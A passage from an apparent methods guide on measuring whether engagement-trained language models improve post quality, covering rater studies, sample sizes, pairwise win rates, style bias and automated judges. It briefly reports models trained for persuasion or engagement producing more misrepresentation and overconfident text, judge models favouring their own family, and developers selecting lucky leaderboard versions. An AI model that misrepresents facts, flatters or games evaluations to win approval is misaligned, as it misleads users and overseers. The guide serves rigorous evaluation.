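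Reliability of this kind matters when the developer wants to know which individual posts are good. A claim about the model depends on the average difference between the two models over all articles, and for that the number of articles usually matters more. Suppose raters score both models' posts on a five-point scale, and the quantity of interest is the trained model's score minus the reference policy's. The true difference varies from article to article with a variance of 0.5, because the trained model does better on some articles than on others. Each rating adds random error with a variance of 1.0. The standard error of the average difference, which measures how far it is likely to be from the truth, is then

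√((0.5 + 1.0/k) / n)

for n articles with k raters each. Three raters on 6 articles give a standard error of 0.37, while three raters on 200 articles give 0.06. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a real gain of 0.2 points would be invisible in the small study and clear in the large one.

The larger study also costs 33 times as much, so it is fairer to compare ways of spending the same 600 ratings:

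| Articles | Raters per article | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 0.29 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 600 | 1 | 0.05 |

A hundred raters can establish almost exactly how the models compare on six articles, but those six may be unusual. Using one rater per article gives the smallest error but no way to measure agreement between raters. To measure it, Hosking and colleagues collected five extra ratings for a random subset of 200 pairs of outputs.

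Many published studies have been too small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated the most common design at a major language-processing conference in 2019, three raters on 100 items. With typical variation, that design could reliably detect only differences of at least about a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a 1-to-5 scale.

Testing the Bluesky claim requires more than 200 articles. If fact-checkers reach different verdicts on the two models' posts for 20% of articles, the developer needs a little over 600 articles to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true five-point gain from zero. Even then, the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points either way, so the observed gain would have to be about 8.5 points to support the claim that the true gain is at least five.

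Some recent research seems to point the other way. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated ways of dividing a fixed budget between items and raters. They found that about 1,000 ratings could be enough for a reliable comparison, but this almost always required more than ten raters per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) concluded that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common measures.

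The difference lies in what they measured. In *Forest vs Tree*, the simulated models produce labels, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", and the better model is the one whose labels match people's. Some of the measures compare the whole spread of opinion, and a researcher can't tell whether 60% or 80% of people find a comment toxic by asking three of them. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend more items for checking a model against the majority vote, and more raters for capturing the range of opinion. A developer should therefore have more posts rated to test whether posts are more accurate on average, and use more raters per post to test whether fewer readers, including those in a small minority, find them offensive.

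Either way, the total number of raters and the number per article both matter. The formula above treats every rating as independent, but a rater who likes the trained model's style will favour it on every article. If this preference has a variance of 0.1 across raters, having the same three people rate all 200 articles raises the standard error from 0.06 to 0.19. Having 60 people rate ten articles each raises it only to 0.08, with the same 600 ratings.

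In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on real data, including social media comments that crowd workers had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. They compared the original labels with a version in which they had scrambled some. They needed 500 ratings to detect the difference in accuracy when their analysis ignored the batches, but 2,500 when it accounted for the same people rating a whole batch. They could do this only because the dataset recorded who gave each rating, which many public datasets leave out.

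### Meta's three annotators

An experiment by Nie and colleagues shows that noise in single judgements can hide a real improvement. They had three annotators independently choose the more engaging reply in each pair of chatbot replies from user traffic. They then trained reward models to predict the choices on three versions of the data: only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, every individual judgement including the conflicting ones, and one randomly chosen judgement per pair.

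The results below are for the reward model that scores each reply separately:

| Training data | Accuracy on single judgements | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All judgements | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random judgement per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training seems to have barely improved accuracy when the model was tested on single judgements, but accuracy rose by about four points on pairs on which all raters agreed, whichever data the model learned from. Nie and colleagues conclude that single judgements are good enough for training, where the noise tends to average out, but too noisy for testing whether training worked.

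When three annotators split two to one, a randomly chosen judgement matches the majority only two-thirds of the time, so a model that always predicts the majority will appear wrong on a third of those pairs. If 40% of pairs were unanimous and the rest split two to one, the best possible accuracy on single judgements would be 80%, and a four-point gain confined to the unanimous pairs would raise overall accuracy by only 1.6 points.

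A quality study should include the pairs on which raters disagree. The unanimous pairs are the easy cases, and keeping only those changes what the study measures. Suppose three raters compare the trained model with the reference policy on 100 articles. They unanimously prefer the trained model's post on 30 and the reference policy's on 10, and they split two to one on the other 60, half in each direction. The trained model wins 75% of the unanimous pairs but only 60% of all pairs. A developer who reported the 75% would overstate how often readers would prefer the new posts.

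The split pairs also contain information that the unanimous ones lack. Two raters may enjoy a joke that the third finds insulting, and a developer would want to know if training had produced more jokes like that. Unanimity doesn't guarantee a sound judgement either, since three people choosing at random between two outputs will all agree a quarter of the time. It is better to report results for all pairs, and separately for the unanimous ones. Nie and colleagues warn that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement, because their annotators were judging engagement, which is a matter of taste.

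### Confidence and fluency

Raters can also agree with each other and still be wrong, particularly about accuracy. Hosking and colleagues tested this by giving models hidden instructions to write either confidently and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. Crowd workers marked the errors in the resulting texts, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300. The crowd workers tended to miss factual errors, and they missed more when the text was confident.

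Crowd workers wrongly reported more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary outputs. The researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' checks may also have been biased, since they knew what they were looking for. They describe those checks as only an estimate of the truth.

Raters may miss more errors in confident posts, and engagement training may make posts more confident because a confident tone may help attract likes. Suppose raters catch 60% of the errors in plain posts but only 40% of those in confident ones. If the reference policy writes plain posts with 10 errors per hundred, and the trained model writes confident posts with 15, raters will find six errors per hundred posts from each. The study would show no change in accuracy, although the trained model makes 50% more errors.

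The halo effect, in which one good quality improves people's judgement of others, also works in reverse. Hosking and colleagues included some responses to a different prompt, and raters correctly scored them lower more than 97% of the time. But the raters also marked these responses as less factual, though the instructions had told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. They seem to have assumed that a response they had judged to be bad was also factually wrong.

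Having different people judge accuracy and style helps. So does requiring raters to copy out the sentence in the article that supports each claim, because they then can't go by tone alone. The developer can also plant errors, for instance by changing one figure in an accurate post, and prepare a confident and a cautious version of the altered post. Comparing the share of planted errors that raters catch in each version shows how far tone is distorting their judgement.

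### Hurried raters and raters who use AI

Planted errors also catch raters who read too fast. Raters paid per item earn more by skimming, which leads them to focus on what is quick to judge, such as grammar and tone. Ordinary attention checks don't detect skimming. The crowd workers had a 97% success rate on mismatched responses but still missed factual errors. Paying raters for a realistic amount of time makes careful reading more likely, and a short pilot with the actual articles shows how much time they need.

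A rater in a hurry may also paste the post into a chatbot and submit its answer. The developer has then paid for a human judgement but received one from an automated judge (a language model that rates outputs), including any biases that model has. Several raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to give the same answers, so agreement statistics would make their ratings look reliable.

AI help can be acceptable if the researchers control it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, only some of the raters saw an AI fact-checking assistant, so the researchers knew which ratings might reflect its help. A developer could also assign the assistant at random and compare how well each group catches planted errors. Without such a comparison, the instructions should forbid chatbots. The developer could then have some raters work in a supervised session and check whether the others' ratings look suspiciously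 different.

### Letting engagement back in

Even careful raters can end up scoring outputs on engagement, the signal the model was trained on, if the rating criteria direct them to it. This risk is greatest when quality depends on a community's own standards, because the obvious way to learn those standards is to look at what the community likes.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Aware Assessment of Social Textual Engagement and Resonance*, faced this problem at Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. They wanted to judge the intrinsic value of users' videos and not their popularity, which depends partly on bots, herd behaviour and the recommendation system. They recruited ten professionals who manage content for a living and had them label 1,485 videos from 30 categories as excellent, good, average or poor. The guidelines named four dimensions:

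- production quality, such as sound, picture and editing
- perceived value, meaning emotional effect or entertainment
- information utility, such as practical knowledge or instruction
- narrative excellence, meaning a coherent structure and original presentation

This is a reasonable way to define quality within a community. The raters know what its members make and watch, and the dimensions let a tutorial and a comedy sketch be good in different ways. The raters were also strict, labelling 72% of the videos average or poor.

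The experts also gave low ratings to some popular content. One video showed a new art book and promised to give away a copy if the video got at least 80 likes and 10 comments. The comments were glowing, though one also asked to be picked for the giveaway. The experts rated the video low because the giveaway had prompted the reaction. They also gave a low rating to a popular sleep-aid livestream because they considered it suggestive.

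However, Li and colleagues also showed the expert raters each video's high-engagement comments and told them to use these as further evidence of whether the video had resonated with the community. This brings engagement back into the measure, because the people who comment on a video are mostly those who chose to watch it, and the high-engagement comments are the ones other viewers liked most. Li and colleagues report a strong correlation between positive comments and expert judgements, but some correlation was inevitable once the experts had read the comments.

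A developer who borrowed this method for Bluesky could keep the knowledgeable raters and the named dimensions but leave out the comments. Perceived value should have its own score, because asking whether a post is entertaining is close to asking whether people will like it. If the developer believes that raters need the comments to understand in-jokes or local customs, the comments could be shown to a random half of the raters. Any difference between the two groups' scores would show how much the comments had influenced the ratings.

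## Running and analysing pairwise comparisons

Raters can also pick the better of two outputs shown side by side. For the Bluesky claim, they would compare the trained model's post with the reference policy's post about the same article. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the trained model's post.

### What people gain and lose by comparing

People use rating scales differently. One rater's 4 is another's 3, and a rater who has just read five dull posts may score the sixth too generously. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people scored how well captions described images. Their average came close to the reference scores, but the correlation between individual raters was only about 0.65. In a side-by-side comparison, a strict rater is equally strict with both posts, so the strictness doesn't affect which one they choose.

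Comparing outputs side by side doesn't always improve agreement between annotators. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) found that annotators agreed more when they saw the two best systems' translations side by side than when they judged one translation at a time. For other pairs of systems, the most consistent method depended on the language.

A comparison produces a winner even when both posts are bad. If unemployment fell to 4.1%, a rater may sensibly prefer a post that gives 4.2% to one that gives 41%, and a model could win every comparison this way without being right. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a public ranking of chatbots in which users can answer "both good" or "both bad" as well as left or right. The ranking counts "both good" and "both bad" as ties, so a developer who borrows this design should report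 the "both bad" answers separately.

A win also doesn't show how much better the winner was, or in what way. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 chatbots, choosing an overall winner and a winner on each of four criteria. Grok 3 came second on task performance and reasoning but eighth on communication style. Prolific, the company behind the project, later reported in *The State of HUMAINE* that the loser was better on at least one criterion in about 17% of votes with a clear winner.

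### Setting up the comparison

Software should randomise which post appears on the left, separately for each rater and article, because people may favour one side. On the website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), people type a prompt and vote between answers from two anonymous models. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported a bias towards the left-hand model in votes collected during ordinary chats. Random order gives both models the same benefit from such a bias, but doesn't remove it.

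Raters also need to be able to call a tie, or those who see no difference will have to guess. The developer should decide beforehand how to count ties. Suppose the trained model wins 30 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 50. Its win rate is 60% without the ties and 55% if each tie counts as half a win. Reporting all three counts lets readers work out either figure.

Each question should cover one criterion. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, participants called a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. So people often pick a favourite even when they see no difference on a criterion that matters. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the ties on safety may occur because the models are similarly safe, or because ordinary conversations rarely test safety. A developer testing accuracy can avoid the second problem by choosing articles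 with many facts to get wrong and giving raters the articles. The results then support claims about only that kind of article.

Separate questions work best when different raters answer each one, because of the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences their answers to specific questions. Prolific found that a single underlying factor explained 65% of the variation in people's answers to five questions.

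Pairwise comparisons also need the shared length limit, and both models should use the same format. Nie and colleagues filter the pairs they use to train their reward model by differences in length and number of emojis, so that it doesn't learn to reward those features. Filtering test pairs this way is riskier because, if engagement training has made posts longer, the pairs of equal length are the ones that training changed least. Setting the limit before the models write and keeping every pair avoids this problem.

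### Comparing conversations

A chatbot's reply depends on the conversation so far, so a longer test needs a rule for which model's replies go into the history. Nie and colleagues show annotators a reply from each model at every turn, then continue the conversation with one of the two chosen at random, regardless of which one the annotator preferred. Over a long chat, each model writes about half of the replies in the history.

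If the preferred reply were always added to the conversation history, a model that won the first few turns would fill the history with its own style. Arena has found some evidence that this affects later comparisons. When it inserted comparisons into existing chats, models had an advantage if the earlier replies came from the same organisation's models. Arena now estimates this effect and corrects for it in its rankings.

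Scale AI continues the conversation with the preferred reply. Its comparisons interrupt real conversations in a chat app, where users would probably object to continuing with a reply they had just rejected. Its analysis corrects for which model was already in the conversation.

Petrova and colleagues sent each message from a participant to both models. This lets people experience a whole conversation with each model, but a follow-up question prompted by one model's reply may make little sense after the other's. Meta's rule avoids that problem, but its annotators never see a full conversation with a single model, so they could miss faults that build up slowly, such as a character repeating the same joke for twenty turns.

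### The Bradley-Terry model

Most rankings based on comparisons use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and calculates the chance that A beats B as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are their strengths. Rearranging gives

a − b = ln(P / (1 − P))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of winning, which is zero for an even match. A win rate of 56.2% corresponds to ln(0.562 / 0.438) = 0.25.

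With only two models, this is another way of writing the win rate. It becomes useful with several, because differences in strength add up. If version 3 is 0.25 stronger than version 2, and version 2 is 0.25 stronger than version 1, then version 3 should be 0.5 stronger than version 1. That gives a predicted win rate of 62%, even if nobody has compared the two. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* is free software that estimates these strengths with confidence intervals.

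The prediction can fail if its assumptions don't hold. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists the main ones: the comparisons are an unbiased sample, a chain of comparisons connects every model to every other, and preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Transitivity is doubtful when raters judge overall quality, because they might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for humour. This is another reason to ask raters about one criterion at a time.

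Petrova and colleagues use a version of the model that allows for ties. It gives a win for A the weight e^η, a win for B the weight e^−η and a tie the weight ν, then divides each weight by the total of all three to get a probability. Here η is A's advantage and ν sets how common ties are. The table shows the same advantage, η = 0.2, on a question with few ties (ν = 0.22) and on one with many (ν = 3.71):

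| | A wins | Tie | B wins | Win rate, ties as half | Win rate, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few ties | 54% | 10% | 36% | 59% | 60% |
| Many ties | 21% | 65% | 14% | 54% | 60% |

In this model, the advantage is the same on both criteria, but people called more ties on the second. Counting ties as half gives 59% on the first criterion and 54% on the second, so a developer might wrongly conclude that the model improved more on the first.

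### How many comparisons?

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of p at the usual 5% threshold, a developer needs about

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

independent comparisons without ties. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For p = 0.55, the formula gives (1.398 / 0.05)², or about 780.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
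|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52.5% | 3,100 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. Before launching their chat characters, Nie and colleagues had people compare each new version with the one before it, and the new versions won 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. By the same formula, detecting a true win rate of 50.2% would take about 490,000 independent comparisons. Nie and colleagues call these results quality gains, although their annotators were choosing the more engaging reply.

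At the other extreme, some evaluations use only a handful of prompts. With six prompts and no real difference between the models, the chance that one model wins all six comparisons is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03, so winning all six is significant at the 0.05 level. The chance that one model wins at least five is 14/64, or about 0.22, so winning five of six is weak evidence of a difference. If one comparison is a tie, no result can reach significance, because winning all of the remaining five gives p = 0.06.

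Even a much better model will usually fail a test that requires it to win all six comparisons. If its true win rate is 80%, it will pass only 0.8⁶ = 26% of the time.

### 520 choices out of 925

The comparison in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is large enough to look convincing. El and Zou trained a language model to write sales pitches for products listed on Amazon, using feedback from customers simulated by another language model. They then showed people pairs of pitches in random order, one from the trained model and one from the same model before training. People chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925 (56.2%).

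If the two models were equally persuasive, the expected number would be 462.5, with a standard deviation of √(925 × 0.25) = 15.2. The result is therefore

z = (520 − 462.5) / 15.2 = 3.78

standard deviations above an even split. The probability of a result at least that far from even in either direction is about 0.00016.

This calculation treats the 925 choices as independent, but they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs of pitches. El and Zou recruited two groups of 20 and removed one person from each for failing attention checks. One group judged 25 pairs and the other 24, for a total of 931 possible choices, of which participants skipped six. Each pair received about 19 judgements, and each person made about 24.

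Choices about the same pair tend to agree. If the trained model happened to write an unusually good pitch for one pair of headphones, most of the 19 people who saw it would choose it, and the nineteenth choice would add little to the first few. Choices by the same person can also agree, as ratings by the same person do. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the result:

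design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of choices in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between choices in the same cluster. For clusters of 10 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Dividing z by the square root of 1.9 reduces it from 3.78 to about 2.7.

The clusters in this study were larger. El and Zou's analysis doesn't estimate the correlations, so the last three rows below show what would happen if they were also 0.1:

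| Clustering | Design effect | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.78 | 0.0002 |
| Clusters of 10 | 1.9 | 2.74 | 0.006 |
| By pair of pitches, 19 choices each | 2.8 | 2.26 | 0.02 |
| By person, 24 choices each | 3.3 | 2.07 | 0.04 |
| By both pair and person | 5.1 | 1.67 | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.1 within pairs would mean that the trained model's true win rate varied across products with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. That seems plausible, since some pitches are much better than others. An equally large spread between people seems less likely when nobody knows which model wrote which pitch. So the trained model is probably more persuasive, but the evidence is much weaker than a z of 3.78 suggests.

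To allow for both kinds of clustering, El and Zou could resample whole products and whole people thousands of times, recalculate the win rate each time and use the spread of the results as the margin of error. A developer planning a new study can multiply the sample size by the expected design effect. With clusters of 10 and a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, the 780 comparisons needed to detect a 55% win rate become about 1,480.

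El and Zou asked people, "Which description would make you more likely to buy the product?" This question suited their purpose, which was to check that persuading simulated customers carried over to real people. But the answers can't show that the trained model's pitches were better by any other standard, even with a larger sample, and El and Zou found more misrepresentation in those pitches. To test quality, they could have given people the original product listing and asked which pitch described the product more accurately.

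### Length and style

Raters may also prefer a post for its length or formatting. In Scale AI's comparisons, replies 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues tested a rule that always predicts people will choose the longer answer. It matched 59.8% of human votes on hard prompts, better than several trained reward models. On questions with checkable answers, the rule picked the correct answer slightly less often than chance.

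Tone matters too. Arena used a language model to classify the tone of chatbots' replies and found that very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. This is a particular concern after engagement training, which may well make a model's tone more enthusiastic.

One remedy is to estimate the effect of style and subtract it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add style to the Bradley-Terry model. With length alone, the log-odds that A beats B become

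a − b + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

where γ measures how much voters favour length. Dividing by the total length makes the difference proportional, so 40 words against 20 counts for much more than 520 against 500. The software estimates the strengths and γ together from all the votes.

Suppose the trained model's posts are always 60 words long, the reference policy's are always 40, and γ is 1. The length term is then 20/100 = 0.2. If the trained model wins 56.2% of comparisons, its log-odds of winning are 0.25, and subtracting the length term leaves 0.05. That corresponds to a win rate of about 51%, so length would account for most of the apparent improvement.

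But the developer couldn't learn γ from those comparisons alone. If the trained model's posts are always longer by the same proportion, the developer can't separate the effect of length from the effect of which model wrote the post. Estimating γ requires pairs in which the length difference varies, ideally including some in which the reference policy's post is longer.

On Arena, the adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tested features including length, headings, bold text and lists, and found that length had by far the largest effect. But they warn that length and quality may be correlated. An answer may be longer because it explains its reasoning, and subtracting the effect of length then also subtracts some of the effect of quality.

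The size of the effect also varies between studies. Prolific analysed 49,383 votes and found that wordier answers did not win more often. After accounting for each model's overall strength, an answer one standard deviation wordier had 0.96 times the odds of winning, which turns an even match into a 49% chance. The same increase in flattery multiplied the odds by 1.12, for a 53% chance, and the same increase in how well the answer achieved the user's goal multiplied them by 1.28, for a 56% chance. A language model scored these features, so the figures depend partly on its judgement. Prolific and Scale AI studied different people, conversations and models, so a developer shouldn't use either company's estimate to correct a new study.

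Controlling post length in an experiment gives a clearer answer than adjusting for it afterwards. The developer could have both models write one post of about 30 words and one of about 60 for each article, then compare posts of the same length. If the trained model wins only when post length is not fixed, its advantage comes from length. Readers may still be better off with the longer posts, so the developer should also report the comparison without length limits.

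### Choosing the best of many versions

A fair comparison can still mislead if the developer runs it many times and reports the best result. In 2025, Meta entered a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on Arena's leaderboard. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025). The model dropped in the rankings when Arena adjusted for tone and emojis.

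Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. Providers with access to private testing could try several versions and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but they also demonstrated the problem directly by entering two identical copies of one model under different names. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was well within the margin of error, yet a company that published only the higher score would have gained several places by luck.

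The same thing happens inside a single company when a team compares many versions of its model with the reference policy. Suppose it tests 20 versions, each with a true win rate of 50% against the reference policy, using 200 independent comparisons per version. The standard error of each win rate is √(0.25 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 such results is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the top version's measured win rate will average about 56.6%.

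Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every score and limit how many versions a developer can test privately. A developer testing its own model can use the first round of comparisons only to choose a version, then compare that version with the reference policy again, using new articles and raters. If the version's 56.6% win rate was luck, the second result will usually fall back towards 50%.

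## Using automated judges and checking for known side effects

Finding new raters for every test is expensive, so developers often use an automated judge for some of the ratings. A judge can rate thousands of posts in an afternoon, but it can repeat the same mistake across all of them.

Before relying on a judge, the developer should compare its answers with human ratings of outputs that were not used to refine the judge's prompt.

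An automated judge's performance depends on the question. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to pick the better of two chatbot replies, and its answers matched their own in 64.5% of 200 comparisons. Crowd workers' majority votes matched the researchers' answers 86% of the time, so the team used crowd workers for these comparisons. They kept GPT-3.5 for narrower questions, such as whether a reply was unfriendly, on which it matched the researchers more than 90% of the time.

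Current models are far better than GPT-3.5, but a high match rate can still mislead when a problem is rare. GPT-3.5 labelled only 9% of the original chatbot's replies unfriendly, so a judge that always answered "no" might have about the same match rate.

### Trained scorers and a panel of judges

In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) tried two kinds of automated judge while training models to give writers feedback on their stories. The first was a set of three small scorers trained on human ratings of 1,920 pieces of feedback. One scored whether the feedback addressed the story's biggest problem, one whether it was specific to the story, and one whether following it would improve the story. The reward was the average of the three scores.

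The second kind was a panel of three larger language models prompted to choose the better of two pieces of feedback. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and the majority vote determined the winner.

Five people with writing or editing experience then rated 600 pieces of feedback. The trained scorers' scores correlated at 0.43 with these human ratings of overall constructiveness, and the panel's correlated at 0.38. With 600 items, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.035, so the gap could easily be chance.

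Neither figure is high. The human raters also disagreed a lot, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31, which limits how well any judge could do. If alpha is roughly the reliability of one rating, the average of five ratings has a reliability of about 0.69, and even a perfect judge would correlate with that average at about 0.83. Both kinds of judge fall well short of 0.83.

The scorers had done better on test examples from their original data:

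| Criterion | Correlation on original test data | Correlation on new human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the biggest problem | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Specific to the story | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Would improve the story | 0.65 | 0.42 |

The new ratings came from different people and covered longer stories, and some of the feedback came from models trained to get high ratings from these scorers. Any of these differences could explain the drop. A developer therefore needs to check a judge on the outputs it will rate, including those of the trained model.

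An automated judge can correlate better with human ratings than another judge and still rank the wrong model higher. Across three story collections, the scorers gave an average of 0.91 to a model trained on all three scores and 0.90 to one trained only on the third. People clearly preferred the second model, rating it 4.01 out of 5 for constructiveness against 3.69 for the first. The panel also ranked the second model higher, although the panel's scores correlated less with human ratings than the scorers' did. The scorers could not have served as an independent measure because they were also the training reward.

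Judges may favour models related to themselves. Stahl and colleagues compared how often each panel member preferred feedback from its own model family with how often the other two members preferred that same feedback. Google's Gemma preferred its own family's feedback 3.8 percentage points more often than the other members did, and Meta's Llama preferred its own 2.6 points more often, while Alibaba's Qwen preferred its own 2.8 points less often. These effects are small, but they could matter when the measured improvement in win rate is only two points. The developer can avoid the problem by choosing a judge from a different family than the model being evaluated.

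### The alternative annotator test

A developer can't tell from a correlation whether a judge is good enough to use. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose holding the judge to the standard of a human annotator. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the test checks whether the judge agrees with the group about as well as the group's own members do.

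The analysis leaves out one person at a time. Suppose three fact-checkers label 100 posts and the analysis leaves out Ann. For each post, it compares how well Ann's label and the judge's label match the other two fact-checkers' labels. If the judge's label matches better on 10 posts, Ann's matches better on 12, and they tie on 78, the judge does at least as well as Ann on 88% of posts and Ann does at least as well as the judge on 90%. The judge falls short by 2 percentage points.

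The test allows some shortfall because an automated judge is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues allow 20 points when the annotators are experts and 10 when they are crowd workers. Here the standard error is 4.7 points, so the judge's shortfall of 2 is significantly smaller than 20 and the judge wins against Ann. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several tests.

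Calderon and colleagues tried six models, the best from 2024, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. But results varied a lot between criteria. When rating summaries, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and consistency (whether a summary agrees with its source). A developer who tested only the overall score might miss that the judge was poor at checking facts.

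The basic test can also pass a judge that misses rare errors. Suppose that 5 of the 100 posts are unsupported and the fact-checkers agree on all 100 labels. A judge that labels every post "supported" ties with Ann on 95 posts and loses on 5. Its shortfall is 5 points, so it passes without finding any errors. A developer looking for rare errors should use the adjustment for unbalanced labels that Calderon and colleagues describe.

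Their test was designed for studies where the same people label every item, but a large study may split its articles among dozens of raters. *AltRA-Test* (2026) handles this by repeatedly sampling items and human labels, replacing one label per item with the judge's, and testing whether agreement gets meaningfully worse. About 100 items are often enough. In experiments on real data, language models passed in about half of the setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

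### Correcting for judge error

A judge can pass such a test and still give a badly wrong estimate of how common a problem is. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a post contains an invented figure, the judge's sensitivity is the share of bad posts it flags, and its specificity is the share of good posts it doesn't flag.

When a problem is rare, a judge's specificity matters much more than its sensitivity. Suppose 20 of 1,000 posts are bad, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.97. It flags 18 of the bad posts and about 29 of the 980 good ones, so most of the flags are false alarms, and the measured rate is 4.7% when the true rate is 2%.

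In general,

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to automated judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction works only if the judge does better than random guessing.

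The developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from outputs that people have labelled. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, did this for GPT-5.4, which judged whether two review comments were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs, a sensitivity of 0.871, and 91 of the 94 others, a specificity of 0.968. The researchers used these figures to correct the rates for 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs came from two human reviewers, but the labelled set included no such pairs. The researchers call the assumption that the error rates carry over "plausible but untested".

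That assumption is risky when comparing two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested it on exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Fiedler then estimated the difference using Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma 3's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 | |
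| Judge, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, with separate human labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Using the same error rates for both models ignored this difference and made the estimate worse than no correction. Using separate rates removed the false confidence, but dividing by Gemma's near-zero score made the interval too wide to be useful.

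PPI++, the method in the last row, relies mainly on the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human rate on labelled posts + λ × (judge's rate on the other posts − judge's rate on labelled posts)

Suppose fact-checkers find that 8% of 300 labelled posts are unsupported. The judge flags 10% of the same posts and 12% of 3,000 unlabelled posts. The judge's rate is 2 points higher on the unlabelled posts, so if λ is 0.6, the estimate becomes 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 9.2%. The method sets a smaller λ for a poor judge, so a useless judge doesn't affect the result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than the older correction for yes-or-no judgements.

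PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead on the biology questions but overstated its lead by about 10 points. When a judge is this poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the correction that gives the most favorable result.

For the Bluesky claim, fact-checkers should therefore label posts from both the trained model and the reference policy, and the developer should report the judge's error rates on each set of posts.

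### Side effects that depend on the signal

Even a perfect judge of overall quality can miss a specific harm, because most posts may get better while a few get much worse. The developer can look for such harms with targeted checks that each count one specific problem, such as invented figures or insults.

Pang and colleagues ran several such checks on BlenderBot, an early Meta chatbot. They had 3.1 million of its messages from conversations with the public between August 2022 and January 2023, along with the users' replies. For each engagement signal, they trained a classifier to predict whether a message would get the desired reaction. The chatbot then generated 20 candidate replies, and they used the one the classifier scored highest.

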